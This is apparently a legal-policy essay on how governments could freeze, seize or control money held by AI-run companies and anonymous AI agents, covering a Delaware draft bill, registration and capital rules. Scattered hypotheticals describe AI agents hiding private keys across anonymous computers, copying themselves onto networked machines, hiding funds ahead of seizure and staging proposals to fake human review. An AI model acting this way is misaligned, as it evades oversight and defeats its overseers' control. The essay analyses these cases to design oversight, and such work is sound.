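The ownerless-property argument is strongest when there is no company. Suppose an AI agent has earned $15 million by writing software for customers it met online, and nobody knows who built the agent. It keeps $10 million in bitcoin and $5 million in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar, in a cryptocurrency wallet. Moving either requires a private key, in effect a very long secret number, that only the agent has.

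The law distinguishes control from ownership, so the agent does not own the coins merely because nobody else can spend them. A thief who copies someone's private key can also spend the coins without owning them. Unlike the Tornado Cash software, the coins are property even if their owner is unknown, because whoever has the key can stop everyone else from using them.

The most likely owner is the person who built the agent or gave it its first funds, by the same reasoning that makes Parent the owner of Orphan, Inc. That person does not lose ownership by being hard to find. If the developer deliberately gave up every claim to the agent and its earnings, the coins might have no owner, and the second premise would be true. The third premise would still be false, because abandoned property usually goes to whoever takes it first. State laws on unclaimed property would not help much either, because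 they order a bank or other business to hand over what it holds for a customer, and no business holds this wallet.

A court could decide who owns the coins without ever finding the developer. Alexander and colleagues describe lawsuits against property itself, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which a court can rule even if the owner is absent or unknown. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the property. Such a suit would give the court authority over the coins, but prosecutors seeking forfeiture would still have to allege an offence.

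If authorities could seize an AI agent's anonymous wallet, they would probably face no opposition. The agent is not a legal person, so it could not file a claim, and a developer who wanted the money would have to come forward. The example firm, by contrast, could hire lawyers to contest every step. Authorities would therefore find it easier to win a court case over an anonymous wallet than over a lawful company's bank account, but much harder to collect the money.

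The government needs the private key to collect the bitcoin. In 2022 federal agents recovered about 94,000 stolen bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, after they decrypted a file of a suspect's private keys. An AI agent also has to store its key where it can use it. If the agent runs on an American cloud company's servers, investigators with a warrant might be able to copy the machine and extract the key. If it has spread itself across anonymous computers in several countries, they might never find it, and a court could then award the government $10 million in bitcoin that only the agent could move.

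The stablecoins are easier to stop, because the main issuers can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. The GENIUS Act, a federal law passed in 2025, requires American issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze or seize their tokens. The Act makes such an order easier to enforce but doesn't supply a legal basis for it. The order must also arrive before the agent swaps its stablecoins for bitcoin, which could take only seconds.

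Some scholars would answer the ownership question by letting advanced AI systems own property. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think this could help the legal system hold such systems accountable. Victims would have someone to sue, and an AI that needed money for its goals would have a reason to obey the law. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI works like fining a person. For this wallet, the change might make forfeiture harder for the government, because the agent could contest it as the owner, while the court would still not have the key.

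A legislature could instead declare that any wallet controlled only by an AI belongs to the state. Officials would then have to identify those wallets, but on a public blockchain an agent's wallet looks much like that of a person who values privacy. A rule that treated every unidentified wallet as ownerless would therefore threaten many people's savings. Fagan's rule of first possession has the same weakness if it extends from the AI's code to its coins, because a bounty hunter who misjudged a wallet would be taking a stranger's money. Federal law currently prohibits breaking into other people's computer accounts, though Fagan notes that legislators could change such rules to permit the capture of untraceable AI.

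## Proposals for new legal authority over AI-run firms

A draft bill in Delaware would let a state official shut down an AI-run company that had committed no crime. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called an artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. Its main purpose is to allow such companies, on the condition that the state can close them.

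An AIC could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state exempts participants from some of its rules. A company, partnership or trust organised in Delaware would sponsor each AIC and own it as its only member. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's Attorney General and chief justice, would choose the sponsors. Each trial could last up to two years. During that time, the AIC could deal only with other organisations, not individuals, so a gift shop like Andon Market would not qualify.

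### Closing a company that has broken no law

Section 8009(e) would let the Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary picks, immediately suspend a sponsor and order its AIC dissolved. The Administrator would need "reasonable grounds" to believe that the sponsor had done, or was about to do, any of six things. Some of these are violations, such as crimes and deceptive trade practices, but conduct "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents" is also enough, and that could describe plenty of lawful behaviour. An official who feared what an AI might do with its profits could plausibly rely on those words before anyone had been hurt.

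The sponsor could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The draft bars judicial review of the committee's decision under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, and any other appeal. The sponsor could still sue the state in federal court for depriving it of property without due process, because a state statute cannot bar that claim. But the sponsor would have joined the programme knowing the terms, so a judge might have limited sympathy.

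The draft has a gap because its grounds concern the sponsor's conduct, yet it treats an AIC as a separate entity from its sponsor. If the AI started doing harm on its own, the sponsor could argue that it had done nothing itself. Officials would probably answer that the test is the sponsor's activity, and they might well win, since two of the six grounds refer to the AIC's authorised purpose and the approved application. The bill would be clearer if it mentioned the AI's conduct.

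Under section 81-601, the Secretary of State, the Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC "for cause". The draft's examples of cause are unlawful activity, having too little capital, having had no AI agent for 30 days, and acting outside the company's statement of purpose. So if an AIC formed to sell accounting software began buying data centres for other uses, the court could dissolve it even though buying data centres is legal. The court could also order a different remedy, which may be the more useful power because a judge could presumably tell the sponsor to replace the AI but leave the business intact.

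Section 81-103 deals with the difficulty of proving what an AI-run company intended. It presumes that an AI agent meant to do whatever it did, and meant to cause any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know every fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its training. This second presumption is broad because a large model can derive a great deal from its training. For example, the law might presume that a new company knew the licensing rules of all fifty states on its first day.

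With these presumptions, claimants in a civil case would not have to argue at length about whether software can intend anything. Prosecutors would benefit much less, because the Delaware presumption applies to an AI agent almost the same wording that led the Supreme Court to reverse a homicide conviction in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). The judge in that case had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts.

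### What happens to the company's money

Dissolving an AIC would not give its money to the state. Under section 81-602, the company must gather its assets, pay its debts and distribute what is left to the member, and section 81-606 puts creditors first. Suppose an AIC has $50 million in assets and $8 million in debts when the Administrator orders it dissolved:

$50 million − $8 million = $42 million for the sponsor

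The sponsor might have to return some of this money, because creditors who come forward later can generally pursue the sponsor for up to the amount it received. The company can cut off many of these claims by giving proper notice. Otherwise, the bill ends the firm without taking its wealth, and it does not stop the sponsor from investing the $42 million in an ordinary AI-run company outside the sandbox.

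The draft also doesn't provide for freezing the company's accounts during the winding up. The sponsor runs the process unless the court has cause to appoint a receiver, and the company can keep trading for a reasonable time to get a better price for its assets. Protecting the company's money therefore depends on the sponsor being able to stop the AI. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to do this, but if the switch failed, the AI might be able to spend the $50 million while the sponsor was still notifying creditors.

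An AIC whose member died or went bankrupt would dissolve at once. This would prevent AICs from becoming the kind of ownerless company that Shawn Bayern described. The draft is less clear about who would receive the remaining money, because it names only "the member", and the AIC would no longer have one. The former member's estate or creditors would have the best claim.

Section 81-901 lets Delaware's legislature amend or repeal the law at any time and apply the change to every existing AIC. Such a reserved power lets a legislature abolish companies it has created, but probably not confiscate what they earned. American states began reserving this power after *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite a college's charter, because the charter was a contract. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881), the Court upheld the repeal of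 a Boston railway's charter but stated that property a company had lawfully acquired would survive such a repeal.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that AI-run companies already have an off-switch, because states can dissolve the companies they create at their discretion. Legislatures can do this if they have reserved the power, but officials have less freedom. To have a corporation dissolved under Delaware's existing corporation law, the Attorney General must persuade the Court of Chancery that it has abused, misused or failed to use its powers. Dissolving the company also leaves the AI system intact, and another copy could be managing another company the same day.

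### The bill's prospects

Two prominent advocates of the draft, John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give AI agents a legal form that people can see and sue. Neither is neutral, since Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would hold the power to close AICs. They write that officials could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, but they don't mention that, under the June draft, the Administrator could order this without going to court.

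Nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. The law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

Even if the bill passed, it would not apply to the example firm, an ordinary company that never asked to join. The bill would create a power over lawful AI-run firms by consent, with sponsors accepting the risk of closure in return for a liability shield and exemptions from some rules. A firm that already runs well without those benefits has little reason to volunteer, though it may be the kind that worries officials most.

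### Requiring a human in control

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) take the opposite approach from Delaware and recommend requiring a natural person (a human) to control AI systems. Their main worry about AI-run companies is political. Companies have gained many of the rights of persons over the centuries, and Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI running a company would in effect inherit those rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

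Legally, these rights would still belong to the company, and its owner could take back control of them. But the example firm's owner gives no instructions, so this would make little practical difference there. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal would address this situation by creating a status-based trigger, the absence of a human in control.

A human-control rule would also counter an incentive to leave AI agents unsupervised. The law professor Noam Kolt, whose work is discussed in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warns that a person's liability for an AI agent can depend on how much control they exercise over it. An operator could then reduce its liability by not supervising its agent. If supervision were compulsory, neglecting it would be a violation.

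The penalty would determine whether officials could reach the firm's money. A fine for having no human in control would create a debt, which the government can already collect from bank accounts. At $100,000 a day, the example firm would owe $3 million after a month, and the owner would probably hire a manager well before that. Legislators could also use the customer checks that banks carry out to prevent money laundering. If banks had to refuse any company that could not name a human who actually ran it, the firm would keep its $400 million but might have no convenient place to hold it.

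In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes a gentler approach that needs no new statute. An AI would run an operating company owned by a human-controlled holding company. The human side could veto decisions and shut the AI down. The operating company's articles (its founding rules) would list events that automatically suspend the AI's authority, including criminal violations, serious security breaches and systematic, unjustified departures from the company's stated purposes. After a suspension, the holding company would take direct control.

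This gets the order right. Control would change hands first, while the money stayed where it was, and the decision whether to close the company would come later. On dissolution, the remaining money would go to the purposes in the articles rather than directly to the owner. Brensing's version commits half of the company's net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy, partly in support of legal recognition for artificial entities. That commitment is unlikely to reassure critics who fear AI-run companies as political donors.

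Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus. The model's weakness is that its safeguards are private. The human who controls the holding company decides whether to use the veto, and an outside official worried about the AI would gain no new power over the money. The model would help only if a legislature made the structure compulsory.

### Registering AI agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* compares AI agents with cars and ships, which must be registered before use on public roads or international voyages. It proposes a register that would tie each agent to an identified legal person and to a record of what that person has authorised it to do. Banks, suppliers and other agents would check the register before dealing with an agent and refuse any without a valid entry.

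Refusals of this kind could work like a freeze. If the example firm's agent lost its registration, the firm would still own its $400 million, but the agent could not use it to buy anything from a business that checked the register. The human owner could still use the money by going to the bank in person, so deregistration would cut off only the AI, which is close to what a worried government wants. It would also take effect as soon as a business checked the register, whereas a court order might take days.

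Other versions of the scheme add financial safeguards. The law professor Kevin Werbach suggests three levels of registration for AI agents, with a surety bond at the highest level so that a fixed sum is available to pay for any damage. Avishka Wickramaratna would register agents with a spending limit, restrictions on borrowing and an expiry date. With a limit of $2 million a day, the example firm's AI would need 200 days to spend its fortune, which would give the owner a chance to notice.

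*Law at the Speed of AI* also argues for registering ownership of the AI systems themselves. If an agent has a registered owner, officials know whom to contact, and a court could more easily find that the same person owns what the agent has earned. Registration would have solved the problem of the $15 million wallet whose creator nobody could find, but a person who wants to release an untraceable agent is the least likely to register it.

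Registration works better when more businesses require it. An unregistered agent could still trade with people who didn't check, and it could spread without buying anything by breaking into other people's computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a simplified experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. A register would not prevent such break-ins, but it would make it harder for the copies to earn and spend money afterwards.

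Any government that adopted registration would also have to decide when it could cancel an entry. The register would add little to existing law if cancellation required proof of a crime. But if an official could cancel an entry because an agent seemed risky, they could cut off a $400 million company from its markets without going to court. The European Union already requires providers of many high-risk AI systems to register them in a public database, but that database records who provides a system and does not control what the system may buy.

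### Capital requirements

Some proposals would let AI-run companies operate if they held enough money to pay for the harm they might do. The Delaware draft requires an AIC to have assets that exceed its debts by a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State sets, and to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. Brensing quotes a related suggestion from Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh that AI agents could have assets in their own names, "capable of being seized by a court" to pay damages.

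An economic analysis by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank shows how owners could get around such rules. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many small companies. If a single company has $50 million and its AI causes $20 million of damage, the victims can collect the full $20 million. If the owner had divided the business into fifty companies with $1 million each, the victims of one company could normally collect only $1 million, even though each company might satisfy the capital rule.

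The fifty companies might also fail at the same time, because the same AI model could be running all of them. If one defect made each company cause $20 million of damage, they would have $50 million between them to pay for $1 billion of damage. The model's developer is in the best position to prevent this, but Zucca calculates that developers currently bear only a small part of the harm caused by defects in their models.

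Copying the capital rules for insurers would not solve the problem. Those rules typically require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years, which leaves out disasters with less than a one in 200 chance in a given year. If a developer's safety work cut the chance of a shared failure from one in 250 to one in 1,000, its required capital might not change, in which case it would gain nothing from the work. Zucca would add up liability across all companies under common control, make developers pay for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover those payments.

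These are sensible ideas for protecting victims, but they would not reach the example firm's money. A capital rule applies when a company has too little money, and officials are worried about this company because it has so much. The Delaware draft even forbids an AIC from paying its owner if the payment would leave the AIC short of capital, so the rule would sometimes keep money under the AI's management.

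| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who would act first | What would happen to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware draft | Harmful conduct, or business outside the approved purpose, among other grounds | The Secretary of State, or a court | Creditors are paid, and the sponsor gets the rest |
| Human-control rule | No human in control | A regulator or a bank | The firm keeps it, less any fine |
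| Brensing's holding company | A crime, or an unjustified departure from the company's purposes | The human-controlled owner | It goes to the purposes in the articles if the company closes |
| Compulsory registration | No valid registration | Anyone the agent tries to deal with | The firm keeps it, but its AI may be unable to spend it |
| Capital rules | Too little capital | A regulator or a court | The owner may have to add more |

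The Delaware draft's ground of harmful conduct is the only trigger that comes close to testing whether an AI is dangerous. The other triggers are easier to prove, because an official can check a register or a balance sheet without understanding the AI. They would also apply to many harmless firms that had made paperwork errors, but not to a dangerous firm whose paperwork was in order.

### Argentina and the US Congress

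Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents own companies, which goes further than Delaware. An AIC always has a member who can be ordered to stop the AI and who receives the money if the company closes, but a company owned by an AI would have no such person. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, asks how a legal system designed for humans could hold software responsible when it acts without human guidance or ownership. A law allowing AI-owned companies would have to settle that question and name someone to receive a company's money after its debts were paid.

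An AI-owned company formed in Buenos Aires under the plan would be foreign to the United States. If the President had declared a suitable emergency, its American accounts would therefore be much easier to block under IEEPA than the example firm's.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most powerful AI systems without taking part. A developer that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also study options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

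The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not give the government power to freeze or seize a company's assets. The government could collect an unpaid penalty like any other debt, and at the minimum rate a developer would owe $400 million after 400 days. But the example firm would not owe this penalty, because it uses an AI system and did not develop one. The bill mentions nationalisation only as an option to study, and a takeover would need another law and probably compensation. One of the many other AI bills introduced in Congress may go further, but this bill is among the toughest on AI developers and relies on testing and fines.

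### Would secure property make AI systems safer?

There is a serious argument for making AI systems' money harder to take. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest that an AI with rights to own property and make contracts would have good reasons to cooperate with humans. They start from a standard problem in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. We can adapt it to a government and a powerful AI with invented scores, where a higher number is better:

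| | Government leaves the AI alone | Government moves against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | AI 3, government 3 | AI 0, government 4 |
| AI resists | AI 4, government 0 | AI 1, government 1 |

The AI scores one point more by resisting, whatever the government does. The government is in the same position, so each moves against the other and both end up with 1, although they could have had 3. Suppose that the AI can trade with humans and keep what it earns, and that this adds two points to each side's score when both are peaceful. Each side then scores 5 if both are peaceful, and would get only 4 by attacking a peaceful partner.

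Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. If the AI expects the government to move against it, resisting still scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. The peaceful outcome therefore depends on trust, and a law that let officials freeze the money of well-behaved AI-run firms could destroy that trust. For example, suppose an AI could hide the example firm's $400 million at a cost of $40 million. If the AI cared only about the money, it would hide the funds as soon as it thought the chance of losing them all was above 10%.

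The objection is strongest against triggers that don't depend on conduct. An AI can protect its money from a law that punishes fraud by not committing fraud, but if a law applies to any AI above a certain level of ability, good behaviour offers no protection and the AI might as well start hiding money early.

One reply is that property rights have never been absolute. Alexander and Simon, who are sympathetic to rights for some future AI systems, accept that states can dissolve corporations. People still invest in corporations because states rarely use this power without a reason and the owners normally get the remaining assets. An AI that reasons well about risk could make the same judgement about a narrow freezing law.

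Hoel and Aguirre object more fundamentally that granting AI systems almost any rights would lead step by step to more rights and finally to humans losing power. Hoel notes that AI systems, unlike ordinary companies, are easy to copy and can argue vigorously for themselves. A bargain with one AI might therefore become a bargain with a million copies. Their prediction is hard to test, but it is a good reason for caution about rights that are difficult to take back.

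The bargain also works only as long as the AI gains more from trade than it could get by force. That may be true of an AI that needs human-built chips and electricity, but the bargain would be a much weaker restraint on one that could make its own. It also isn't obvious that present AI systems want money for themselves. If they don't, they won't be provoked by the threat of losing it or reassured by the promise of keeping it.

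The argument seems much stronger against confiscation than against a short freeze. Alexander and Simon make a similar distinction between deleting an AI and pausing it. They compare a pause to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people to protect the public without permanently ending their freedom. Quarantine is an especially good comparison because an infected person has usually done nothing wrong. A government that promptly returned the money if its fears proved wrong would give an AI some reason to wait for the result.

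### Which firms would a new law cover?

A legislature that wanted to reach the example firm would first have to define an AI-run firm. The obvious method is to count decisions, but a count ignores how important each decision is. Suppose a furniture company led by a human chief executive makes 10,000 decisions in a typical week. An AI makes 9,500 of them, such as when to reorder screws and how to answer customers. Humans make the other 500, including whom to hire, how much to borrow and whether to open a warehouse.

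A law that covered firms whose AI made more than 90% of decisions would include the example firm, though few people would say that an AI runs it. The law would also be easy to avoid, because the firm's owner could pay someone to approve paper clip orders until the AI's share fell to 89%. Counting dollars instead of decisions would help, but an AI could then give a human a single annual budget to sign, covering most of the firm's spending.

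The table shows how four possible definitions apply to the example firm, the human-led furniture company, and a version of the example firm that has hired a human to approve whatever the AI suggests.

| Definition of an AI-run firm | Example firm | Human-led firm with 95% of decisions made by AI | Example firm with a human who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes more than 90% of decisions | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
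| No human is able to stop the AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI acts without routine human supervision | Covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| No human independently reviews major decisions | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The second definition is too narrow because it would miss the example firm, whose owner could stop the AI but never does. The third resembles the Delaware General Assembly draft, which defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft also requires the agent to be pursuing "specific, predetermined goals", which could exclude an AI that had begun to choose its own goals, the kind most likely to alarm officials.

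The fourth definition gives the most sensible results. It would need a list of major decisions, such as large purchases, new lines of business and changes to the AI itself. It would also need a test of whether the human judges proposals independently, because someone who approves 1,000 proposals in an hour can't have reviewed them properly. Firms could fake evidence of independence by having the AI make a few bad proposals for the human to reject. Still, a court can ask a manager to explain a decision, which will be difficult for a manager who approved proposals without reviewing them.

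A minimum size would exempt small businesses, but it would encourage the splitting that Zucca describes. If the law applied to firms with more than $10 million, an AI could divide $400 million among fifty companies with $8 million each. The law would have to count companies together when they had the same owner, and perhaps when the same AI agent managed them for different owners. It should not do so merely because they used the same model, since thousands of unrelated businesses may rent that model from one developer.

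### The finding, the freeze and the money

To allow a freeze, the statute should require a finding about the particular AI system as well as proof that the firm is AI-run. Otherwise, the law would treat every AI-run firm as dangerous. "Harmful to the interests of this State" is too vague a standard for a law that firms cannot choose to avoid. Better grounds would be that the AI had hidden transactions from its owner, kept operating after a human told it to stop, or failed a safety test that the law described in advance. Firms could learn what these rules required and try to comply, which would also answer part of Salib and Goldstein's objection.

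A failed safety test is the most important of these findings, because it could justify acting before the AI had done anything wrong, but it is also the least reliable. Suppose that one AI system in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 AI-run firms, 9 of the 10 dangerous ones would fail, but so would about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. More than four-fifths of the firms that failed would therefore be harmless. A failed test might be enough to justify a brief freeze while experts looked more closely, but it would be poor evidence for anything permanent.

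A new statute could reasonably borrow its first time limit from money-laundering law, which already lets a court freeze property for up to 14 days without telling the owner first. The government would then have to prove its case to a judge at a hearing. If it succeeded, the judge could extend the freeze for 90 days at a time, up to a fixed limit. Without that limit, the freeze would be open-ended, like those under IEEPA, and officials would have little reason to finish their investigation.

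The freeze should also have exceptions, like those OFAC can license, that let the firm pay its computing supplier only for storing the AI and pay everyone else as normal. Without such exceptions, an innocent owner could get back all the firm's cash and still lose the business. Legislators could require the government to pay for that loss if its finding was wrong. This would make officials more careful, but it might also make them too slow.

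Finally, the statute would have to specify where the money goes. The simplest option is to leave it in the company's account to earn interest. At 5% a year, $400 million would earn about $4.9 million over 90 days. If the judge confirmed the finding, a human manager would take over and the company would keep its money. If the owner preferred to close the business, creditors would be paid first and the owner would receive the rest, as in the Delaware draft. If no owner could be found, the state could hold the money as it holds the contents of inactive bank accounts, until someone proved a claim.

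The court could also bar the owner from giving the money to the same AI in a new company until the AI had passed its test, and fine an owner who disobeyed. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the owner might use a slightly modified copy under another name, and someone would have to decide how different an AI must be to count as a new one.
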